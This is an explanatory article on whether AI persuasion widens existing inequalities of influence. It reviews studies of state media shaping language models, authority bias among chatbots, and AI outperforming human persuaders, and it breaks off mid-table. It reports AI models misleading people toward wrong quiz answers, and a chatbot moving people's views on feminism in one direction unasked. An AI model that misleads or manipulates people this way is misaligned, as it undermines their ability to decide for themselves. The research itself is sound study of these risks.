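# How AI could widen existing inequalities of influence and persuasion

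## What is the argument that AI will widen existing inequalities of influence?

Some people and organisations have much more influence than others because they have more money, a larger audience, higher status or their own newspaper. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now argue a case in conversation with many people at once. Researchers disagree about how this will affect these differences in influence.

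Those who expect AI to widen existing inequalities of influence think that the better-placed side will generally gain more from it unless someone deliberately intervenes. Suppose that a well-funded political campaign wants its country to cut foreign aid, a small charity wants the aid to continue, and both get the same chatbot on the same day. The charity, which could never afford canvassers, can now put its case to anyone willing to type a reply. The campaign can do that too, but it also has a list of several million voters, staff who know how to test a message, and a budget for advertisements that bring people into the conversation.

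### The terms

Influence is the ability to change what other people believe, want or do. Persuasion is influence through reasons or information that people can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they cannot properly weigh what they are told. A chatbot can persuade people by listing true facts about a government's aid budget, but if it poses as a worried neighbour while doing so, it is manipulating them.

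Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong because it subverts another person's power to decide. Lawmakers need a definition that a court can apply. The European Parliament's 2023 wording, which El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote, covers techniques that distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

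The campaign and the charity are both deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI model to persuade others. A developer is a company or state that trains a model and controls how it behaves. Persuasion normally requires an intention, which a chatbot may not have. Treating the deployer as the persuader avoids this problem. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, does this by classing AI as a persuasive technology, much like radio or television, and assigning the intention to whoever runs it.

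Reach is the number of people a persuader can get to see or answer a message, regardless of how well the message works. In the example, the two chatbots work equally well, and the campaign's advantage comes almost entirely from its reach.

### Five premises

The argument needs five claims to be true.

1. Influence is already unequal.
2. AI adds speed, scale, intimacy and persuasive skill.
3. These additions work in ordinary life as well as in experiments.
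4. The gains go mainly to those who are already ahead, as deployers or as developers.
5. No counterforce arises by itself.

The inherited concentration of influence is the unequal distribution that existed before AI and that AI enters or learns from. It is harder to establish than unequal spending. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, put spending over the 2024 American election cycle at more than $15 billion. They also cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. If money, audience and status changed no minds anywhere, the argument's premise would be false, because there would be no advantage in influence for AI to widen. The experiments don't show this. They concern choices between candidates, which depend heavily on long-standing party loyalties, and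 they don't measure what money buys in fundraising, in lobbying, or on questions where people have no settled view.

Speed, scale, intimacy and skill are separate advantages, and AI could have some of them without the others. Speed is how fast a persuader can answer, and scale is how many conversations can run at once. Intimacy is the trust and personal knowledge that build up in one-to-one conversation, and skill is how much a given message sways its reader. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives reasons to expect AI to be a strong persuader. A model can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, it does not tire, it often costs less than a person, and it can return to someone as often as needed. The paper also gives reasons for doubt, since a chatbot has no body language or first-hand experience, and people may distrust a machine if they distrust the company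 or government behind it. The premise fails if AI persuades no better than existing methods and no more cheaply. Skill alone cannot settle this, because a moderately skilled chatbot could still matter a great deal if it were cheap enough.

AI persuasion that works in experiments may not work on people who have not agreed to take part in a study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) leaves open whether people would keep up long political discussions with an AI when no survey asks them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), arguments that an assistant slipped into everyday conversations had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation about the issue. The premise that AI persuades people in everyday life is false if they mostly avoid persuasive chatbots, ignore them or soon forget what they said.

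The claim about who gains would be false if cheap AI helped the charity more than the campaign. But "more" has two meanings here, and the charity could gain more in one sense and less in the other. The numbers in the table are invented, and each side's total is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the points each person moves on a scale of agreement.

| | Campaign | Charity | Ratio | Gap |
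|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000,000 people × 1 point | 10,000 people × 1 point | 100 to 1 | 990,000 |
| Same chatbot, same reach | 1,000,000 people × 5 points | 10,000 people × 5 points | 100 to 1 | 4,950,000 |
| Same chatbot, charity reaches ten times as many | 1,000,000 people × 5 points | 100,000 people × 5 points | 10 to 1 | 4,500,000 |

In the last row, the charity has closed most of the gap as a ratio but fallen much further behind in absolute terms. The absolute gap is the better guide when two sides pull the same public in opposite directions, because the difference between their efforts is what remains. The ratio is more useful for judging whose case people hear at all. Depending on the measure, the last row could describe AI either reducing inequality of influence or widening it.

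Inequalities of influence might be limited without deliberate intervention if rivals cancel each other out or audiences learn to discount what chatbots tell them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which elites pay to shape public opinion. In the model, cheaper persuasion pushes elites towards dividing the public, but competition between them can reverse this. The result concerns polarisation, so it applies to inequality only by analogy. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief warning about AI persuasion cut its effect by about 48 per cent. This is evidence that intervention can work, but somebody has to decide to issue the warning, so it doesn't refute the premise that no counterforce will arise on its own.

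### From a shift in power to a wider gap

Burtell and Woodside, then at Yale, made an early and slightly different version of this argument. They expected AI to shift persuasive power towards whoever could use it best, and compared it to the internet, which had strengthened the politicians who knew how to exploit it. That shift would widen existing inequalities only if those who used AI best already had more influence than others.

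Of the four factors they discuss, money most directly supports the claim that AI will widen existing inequalities of influence. If a company sells persuasion as a service, they argue, a buyer might need only money to persuade a large audience. Personal data favours organisations that already hold a lot of it. Expertise in AI matters most where no commercial product exists, for instance because regulators have forbidden one. Regulation could also shift power to states and criminals, who may be the ones left using some kinds of persuasive AI if the law keeps companies away from them.

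Some of the evidence is thin. Burtell and Woodside cite marketing figures to support the claim that persuasion works best when it is personal, including one that 76 per cent of customers feel frustrated when recommendations are not personalised. That figure reflects what customers like and does not measure whether a personal message changes anyone's mind.

Their reasoning about incentives has held up better. A developer loses customers if its model states obvious falsehoods, so it has some commercial reason to prevent them. It has no comparable reason to prevent persuasion, or falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch. They therefore warn that, "absent conscious intervention", persuasive AI may erode human control, a fear that *Risks from AI persuasion* extends to stable authoritarianism in the worst case. They add that if machines come to hold most persuasive power, what people believe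 may depend on the very small group who administer those machines.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which influence could concentrate. One is the deployer route, in which power goes to those who can most readily obtain and use the best systems. In practice, these could be large companies, political campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on persuasion and could use AI to replace the professionals they now employ for text-based campaigns.

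The developer route works even when everyone has equal access. If the campaign and the charity can both use the best model for free, its developer still decides which positions it will argue for. If the model is built not to argue for cutting aid, the campaign loses that contest whatever its budget. Equal access would therefore block the deployer route but not the developer route, and it might make matters worse by leaving every side dependent on the same few suppliers.

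*Automatic Authorities* (2024) uses a distinction from political philosophy that fits the two routes fairly well. "Power to" is the capacity to bring about results, and "power over" is a relation in which one party is subject to another. The paper concludes that AI increases "power to" for people who are already privileged. A deployer with a better chatbot gains power to change opinion, and a developer who can refuse that deployer's arguments has power over the deployer as well.

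Hackenburg and colleagues present all this as a possibility, and they also describe the opposite one. If highly capable persuasion becomes cheap and widely available, small charities and grassroots activists could compete with better-funded rivals. AI conversations also contain a lot of information, so they could leave citizens better informed, provided the information is accurate and people can absorb it.

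### Hypersuasion and its critics

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024) gives the most alarming description of what AI adds. He uses "hypersuasion" to mean a pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely, by guiding their thoughts, beliefs, emotions and actions in directions set beforehand by algorithms. He attributes this ability to AI's personalisation, efficiency and predictive power. His examples range from the next film someone watches to the politics they find convincing. The methods include recommending, withholding information, targeting small groups of voters and faking videos.

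Much of this influence is not persuasion in the sense defined above. A recommender system that never shows someone a news story offers no reasons that the person could inspect or reject. Hypersuasion could therefore affect even people who are very hard to persuade by argument, so Floridi's position depends less on the quality of AI's arguments than the name suggests. Other philosophers do focus on argument. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and warns that people would then have grounds to doubt any belief they had been argued into.

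McKenna finds Floridi unnecessarily alarmist, for two reasons. First, in the experiments he reviews, AI was about as persuasive as humans, or slightly more so when the model had information about its audience. Second, he argues that people have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, and that this vigilance is why propaganda and marketing usually achieve little. The first reason is now weaker, because the AI persuaders tested by Hackenburg and colleagues have beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. Vigilance may still limit how far any human or machine can move an audience, but AI could get closer to that limit than people do.

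McKenna still worries, and his argument does not depend on AI being exceptionally persuasive. He pictures a "marketplace of arguments" that a society draws on when it discusses what to do. Adding to it used to take time and labour. Now anyone running a capable model can fill it in minutes, but very few companies can build such models. Even if the arguments are genuine and their sponsors believe the conclusions, he argues, a handful of actors would decide which arguments the public mostly encounters. His claim about barriers to entry is stronger for building models than for running them. Burtell and Woodside had already noted that anyone could run an openly released model the size of GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, on rented hardware for less than $20 an hour.

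The opposing view is that AI adds little to existing means of mass persuasion. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, but they object that a message has to reach people and hold their attention before it can persuade them, and attention is scarce. Voters in an election already face more messages than they can take in, and most people get their political news from a few sources they trust. Simon and Altay also find that the large effects others had predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon repeats the point and worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news media will damage public trust.

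This is a good argument against the fear that AI will swing elections, but it is less reassuring about inequality. If attention is the bottleneck, those who already have it hold what AI cannot easily supply. The charity's new chatbot may go unused while the campaign's advertisements send people to its own chatbot. Simon and Altay themselves count amplifying social inequalities among the real risks of AI.

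### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talk with a persuader. Answers also change for other reasons, so the researchers question a control group whom nobody tries to persuade and subtract that group's change. For example, if average agreement with keeping the aid budget rises from 40 to 54 among people who talk to the AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 14 minus 1, or 13 percentage points.

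A percentage point here is one point on the scale of agreement, so an average shift of 13 points does not mean that 13 per cent of voters changed sides. Everyone may have shifted by 13 points, or a quarter of the people may have shifted by 52 while the rest stayed put. The result also depends on the choice of control group. In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the result excludes any effect of merely talking to a chatbot.

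The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Researchers divide an effect by it to compare studies that used different scales. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale.

People who agree with a statement on a rating scale also may not act on it. To measure action, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children, so one percentage point meant an extra penny per person on average. Answers given minutes after a conversation also may not last. When the same researchers repeated their attitude questions five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone.

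None of these measures captures reach. The researchers recruit the audience and pay people to stay, so the campaign's voter list and advertising budget, which made up most of its lead over the charity, would give it no advantage in such an experiment.

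## What inequalities of influence does AI inherit?

AI inherits inequalities of influence in two ways. First, it enters societies where influence is already concentrated. Second, language models learn from the text those societies produce, so whoever wrote most of that text may have more effect on the models' answers. Influence would still be concentrated even if every model were perfectly neutral, and giving every deployer the same budget would not change whose text the models learned from.

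### What existing influence rests on

Inequality of attention on social media is the easiest to measure. Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention inequality in social media*, found that the top 20 per cent of Twitter users had more than 96 per cent of all followers and 93 per cent of retweets. The gap was self-reinforcing, because users who were often mentioned and retweeted tended to gain followers, while those who got little attention tended to lose them. Posting is also unequal. Among American adults who use TikTok, according to the Pew Research Center, the quarter who post the most make 98 per cent of the public videos, and about half have never posted one.

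In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern lasts and holds across platforms. They divided posts from X, YouTube and Gab, a network with much looser moderation, into five-day windows. Within each window, they scored each user by the median number of likes or comments on their posts, so that one viral post could not make an ordinary user look popular. Inequality stayed fairly stable over time on each platform, whatever its size, topics or rules.

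Platforms also choose whom to recommend. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined what X showed to politically neutral accounts during the 2024 American presidential election. Right-leaning users received 35 per cent of the exposure that went to the 50 most recommended users, and left-leaning users received 22 per cent.

These figures measure reach and don't show that anyone changed their mind. There is better evidence for the influence of owning a news channel, because researchers can compare votes in places with and without the channel. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added the conservative channel by 2000 with towns whose companies had not. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns with Fox News. This implies that the channel convinced between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican,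 depending on how one counts the audience.

People and groups with money can buy airtime on channels that others own and hire professionals to write and test their advertisements. A typical American congressional campaign spends almost half its budget on television advertising, according to research cited in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). Status also brings influence, because people tend to give the same claim more weight when it comes from a high-ranking source, which psychologists call authority bias.

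### Lukes's three faces of power

In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes described three faces of power. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) summarises them as the ability to make decisions and control resources, the ability to set the agenda, and the ability to shape what people perceive, want and believe.

In the dispute over foreign aid, the campaign uses the first face if it gets parliament to vote for the cut. It uses the second if it influences what parliament debates, so that the aid budget comes up every year and tax relief for the campaign's donors never does. It uses the third if it leads voters to think of aid as waste without ever hearing an argument about it. Bahrami's own example of the third is the American Dream, the idea that anyone can succeed through hard work, which can make wealthy people's advantages look natural.

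Persuasion experiments mostly miss agenda-setting and the slow shaping of wants. The researcher picks the issue and shows it to everyone, so nobody can gain influence by keeping it out of sight, and a survey taken minutes later cannot detect how desires were shaped over decades. Advertisements could therefore barely change votes even if their sponsors were very powerful. But the slow shaping of wants, the third face of power, is also hard to test, because someone whose wishes were shaped by others and someone who arrived at the same wishes alone may give identical answers to every question a researcher asks.

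### How much powerful persuaders achieve

Well-funded professionals change few minds with any one message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 real advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments. They showed some people a campaign advertisement and others one for car insurance, then asked everyone about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

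A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advertisement wins over independents and annoys everyone else. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack and promotional advertisements, and in battleground and safe states. In a later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), online advertisements seen more than 1.1 million times also had only a small effect on vote share.

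Political advertising can favour the rich even when its effects are small. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 617 advertisements that left-leaning American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the less prominent races of 2018, 1.2 points in those of 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Many advertisements were 50 per cent better or worse than average, and neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which, so campaigns had to test them.

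Testing an advertisement costs about the same however many people later see it. In the 2020 presidential race, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average shifted vote choice by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.8. Choosing it over an average one would therefore gain 3,000 extra votes if a million people saw it, but only 30 if 10,000 did. Real gains would be smaller, because the surveys measured vote choice immediately and Hewitt and colleagues expect much weaker effects in the field. Several of them have also worked for Swayable, which sells these tests, but they analysed its complete archive and so could not pick out flattering results. Any campaign could buy the tests, but the best-funded ones benefited most because they could show the winning advertisement to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

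Averages over a whole target population also mix up how many people a message reached with how well it worked. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, separate the two with a measure they call the persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced:

persuasion rate = 100 × (extra share who act) ÷ (extra share who got the message × share who would not have acted anyway)

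In New Haven in 1998, for example, 47.2 per cent of the people on canvassers' lists voted, compared with 44.8 per cent of a control group. The canvassers had reached only 27.9 per cent of their list, and 55.2 per cent of the control group had not voted. The persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.024 ÷ (0.279 × 0.552), or about 15.6 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give these rates for a range of messages:

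| Message | Behaviour | Extra share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Door-to-door fundraising for an out-of-state charity, Chicago suburbs, 2008 | Giving money | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Fox News on cable, 28 American states, 2000 | Voting Republican | 3.7% | 11.6% |
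| Independent television station NTV, Russia, 1999 | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 47.0% | 7.7% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Saying one voted Democratic | 94.0% | 19.5% |

These rates are much higher than the effects of single advertisements would suggest. The comparison is loose, because getting supporters to the polls is easier than changing whom they support, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate is not fixed by human nature. Still, sustained exposure to a newspaper or channel seems to have a larger effect than a 30-second advertisement, which gives an advantage to whoever owns the outlet. The owner need not be an ally of the government, since NTV helped the opposition.

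Credibility also limits owners' influence, because readers apparently discount a source whose opinion they could have guessed. The *New York Times* endorsement of the Democratic candidate in 2000, which everyone expected, persuaded about 2.0 per cent of those not already convinced. A surprising endorsement by a Denver newspaper persuaded 6.5 per cent.

Face-to-face canvassing is limited by labour. In New Haven, canvassers gained one extra voter for about every 42 people on their list, of whom they spoke to about 12. At the same contact rate, a campaign with a list of a million people would need 279,000 conversations. If each lasted ten minutes, they would take 46,500 hours, or about 23 people working full time for a year, not counting time spent walking between doors. A rich campaign can pay for this, but a charity with devoted volunteers can do some of it for free, so expensive labour has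 not always favoured the rich. An AI that could hold the conversations would reduce the advantage of having paid staff or volunteers.

Party loyalty limits how much anyone can sway voters. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that tactics that work early in an election usually stop working as the vote approaches. Campaigns change minds more easily in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose. Views on the aid budget may also be easier to change than votes in a presidential race.

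### Whose words the models learn from

A language model first learns by predicting text, much of which its developer gathers from the web. State media have an advantage here because governments give their news away, while many independent publishers are making their work harder to get. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them on China, that test whether this advantage affects models' answers.

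CulturaX is a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long runs of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

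Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by giving Llama 2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, further training on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time when questioned in Chinese. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

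Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model. Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and had nine research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they split about evenly. Larger models showed a wider gap. When another model did the judging, it rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 84.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5.

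The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers, for those with a less free press, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in a newer audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries.

The size of a language also matters. English dominates most training text, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are scarce in that text and largely confined to one country. Someone who asks about politics in Turkmen may therefore get an answer drawn from a small pool of writing, a large share of it from the government. English answers are not neutral either, but the international pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish as the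 comparison language. A smaller test on national vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities shape answers in much the same way, so the mechanism can also spread good information.

The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and Chinese text written without state influence may also be more favorable to China than English text is. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six. The Llama experiment makes their argument fairly convincing, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese news about similar events.

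### Status among chatbots

Models may also learn habits of deference. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had chatbots talk to each other while playing 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher.

People in charge tend to say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates. In 576 simulated conversations, four of the six models did the same. When GPT-4.1 played the senior role, for example, "we" and similar words made up 3.7 per cent of what it wrote, compared with 2.9 per cent in the junior role. Junior people also often adapt to the other speaker's style more than senior people do. In a further 1,270 conversations, most of the models adapted to each other's style, but the difference between the senior and junior roles was not statistically significant.

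Vijjini and colleagues tested influence more directly. They started conversations with arguments from a set of human dialogues and varied whether the senior or the junior character was doing the persuading. Every model was persuaded more often by the senior character. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, was persuaded 25.0 per cent of the time by the junior character and 30.9 per cent by the senior one. For GPT-5, the figures were 15.7 and 18.2 per cent. Another AI judged who had been persuaded, and human checkers agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

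The gap was generally smaller in larger models, so it may shrink further as models improve. Telling GPT-5 to show no authority bias reduced its gap to 0.2 points, but the model also stopped deferring to almost anyone, which is a problem when the junior speaker is right. A second stage of post-training, which teaches models to give the answers people prefer, made little difference in the two models the researchers checked. They infer that the bias comes mainly from the original training text.

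No human took part in these conversations, so they are not evidence that chatbots make people more deferential. The bias could still matter if people let AI agents read messages and weigh advice for them, because the agents might give an argument from a well-known name more weight than it deserves.

### From skewed answers to changed minds

The studies by Waight and colleagues and by Vijjini and colleagues measure only what models write. A skewed source can produce a skewed answer that nobody reads or that readers ignore. To find out whether a model's own leaning influences people, researchers have to measure how people respond to its answers.

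*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in Britain. Participants rated feminism from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far), and most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. In others, they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

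Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot was assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those whose chatbot was assigned the opposite view moved only 0.38 points towards it. A chatbot with no assigned view still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The leaning also affected how well the model argued. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7 per cent when it took the other side. Two deployers may therefore get unequal help from the same chatbot if it argues one's case worse than the other's.

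There are other explanations for these results. The control group spoke to no one, so part of the 0.37 points could come from having any conversation about feminism, perhaps with a wish to sound fair-minded. Frantzi and colleagues add that good arguments for the "too far" side may be scarcer. The leaning could also come from OpenAI's post-training, a stage at which a company can deliberately steer a model, rather than from the text the model first learned from. The study tested only one topic and one model, which has since been retired, but it does show that a chatbot can move people's opinions in one direction when nobody has asked it to.

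No study here follows the whole path from a newspaper through a model to a reader's opinion. A chatbot could either weaken or strengthen the influence of Chinese state media on readers. Its answer in Chinese can be more favorable to the government than its answer in English and still be more critical than anything in the local press, in which case readers would encounter a wider range of views. But readers can learn to distrust a newspaper by name, and a chatbot removes that name, which Waight and colleagues compare to laundering. Readers would then have less information for the vigilance that McKenna expects to protect them.

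An inherited leaning widens existing inequalities only if it favours people who were already influential. State media were, since the governments behind them already control what their citizens read. It is less clear whether the feminism result favours the more influential side. Frantzi and colleagues cite a survey in which 47 per cent of Britons said that women's equality had gone far enough, so the model leaned against the view of nearly half the country.

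## Are language models more persuasive than people?

If a campaign already employs good canvassers, a chatbot that argues only as well as they do may save it money but won't add persuasive skill. Until 2025, most evidence suggested that language models were as persuasive as people, but not more. Since then, AI models have been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, by roughly five points on a 100-point scale.

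### Early comparisons found a tie

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. The AI took roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist and doctor, and overall it persuaded people about as well as humans did. It was worse at changing what people said they intended to do, but no worse at changing their attitudes or actual behaviour. The article came out in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have tested a modern language model.

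*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against professional political consultants. The 4,955 American participants, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, each read one message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether American elections are rigged. Each message argued for or against a position. Consultants wrote some of the messages, and GPT-4 wrote the rest, either in its ordinary style or while imitating the language and beliefs of one of the two parties.

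The researchers expected the imitation to help, because people tend to listen to those who seem similar to them. It made no reliable difference overall, perhaps because GPT-4 was not very good at it. Participants correctly guessed which party it was imitating only 46 per cent of the time.

In its ordinary style, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against one, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The lead came from messages associated with the American right. When GPT-4 imitated the reader's own party, it beat the consultants by 6.7 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 5.9 points when arguing against vaccine mandates and 4.9 points when arguing for deportations. On the three opposite positions, it did about as well as the consultants. Any lead over human persuaders depends partly on who they are, so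 GPT-4 may have been unusually good at making the right-wing case, or the consultants may have been unusually bad at it.

The best-known evidence that language models and people are about equally persuasive is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, which had 17,422 participants and tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet against people. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

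The 12 results behind the average varied a lot, and about 76 per cent of that variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues checked whether the model, the subject or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation. None did on its own, but together they seemed to explain most of it. Compared with people, models did much better in conversations than in single messages.

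That combined calculation estimated six numbers from 12 results, so it could have fitted the data closely by chance, as Hölbling and colleagues warn. It also ranked GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

### Against people paid to persuade

In one of the seven studies, AI was clearly more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants. The researchers assigned the persuader an answer to argue for on each question, and about half of these answers were wrong. Human persuaders earned extra money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

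Quiz takers chose it 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time with a person, a lead of 7.6 points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 10.6). Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the effect on accuracy is easier to interpret:

| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
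| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than people at persuading quiz takers to choose correct answers, and also at persuading them to choose wrong ones. Its lead was larger for wrong answers, partly because people who took the quiz alone already got 70 per cent right, which left persuaders less room to raise scores than to lower them.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, quiz takers chose the assigned answer 62.6 per cent of the time with DeepSeek and 59.3 per cent with people, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek misled them more often, 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.2 per cent for people. This comparison is weaker than the first because it reused the human results from the Claude study, so quiz takers could not be randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person.

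Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Quiz takers showed no similar loss of trust in human persuaders.

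This looks like the vigilance that McKenna expects to protect people from propaganda. But vigilance is fairly easy in a quiz, because many people know some of the answers and can tell when the persuader is misleading them. Someone who hears a false figure about the foreign-aid budget usually has nothing to compare it with.

The human persuaders were also fairly easy to beat. They averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, even though they had money at stake. Liu and colleagues also linked Claude's success to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which make a speaker sound certain. In later experiments, AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won, so a confident style can't fully explain its success.

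Another of the seven studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that when GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64.4 per cent of the debates that did not end in a tie.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who would be harder for language models to beat at persuasion. They ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in research for pay.

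In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten statements about British policy. Software randomly matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot that served as the control, without telling them whether their partner was human. Partners took turns typing, typically for 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

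The researchers chose four groups of human persuaders:

- The random laypeople were 132 Prolific members, broadly representative of the British population.
- The selected laypeople came from a separate tournament, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth, and 87 took part.
- The elite debaters were 56 people who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.
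- The professional canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The debaters also voted on which positions they expected to argue best, and every other group, including the AI, argued the same ones. All the human groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The laypeople from the tournament and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to AI. Brackets in the table show 95 per cent intervals.

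| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
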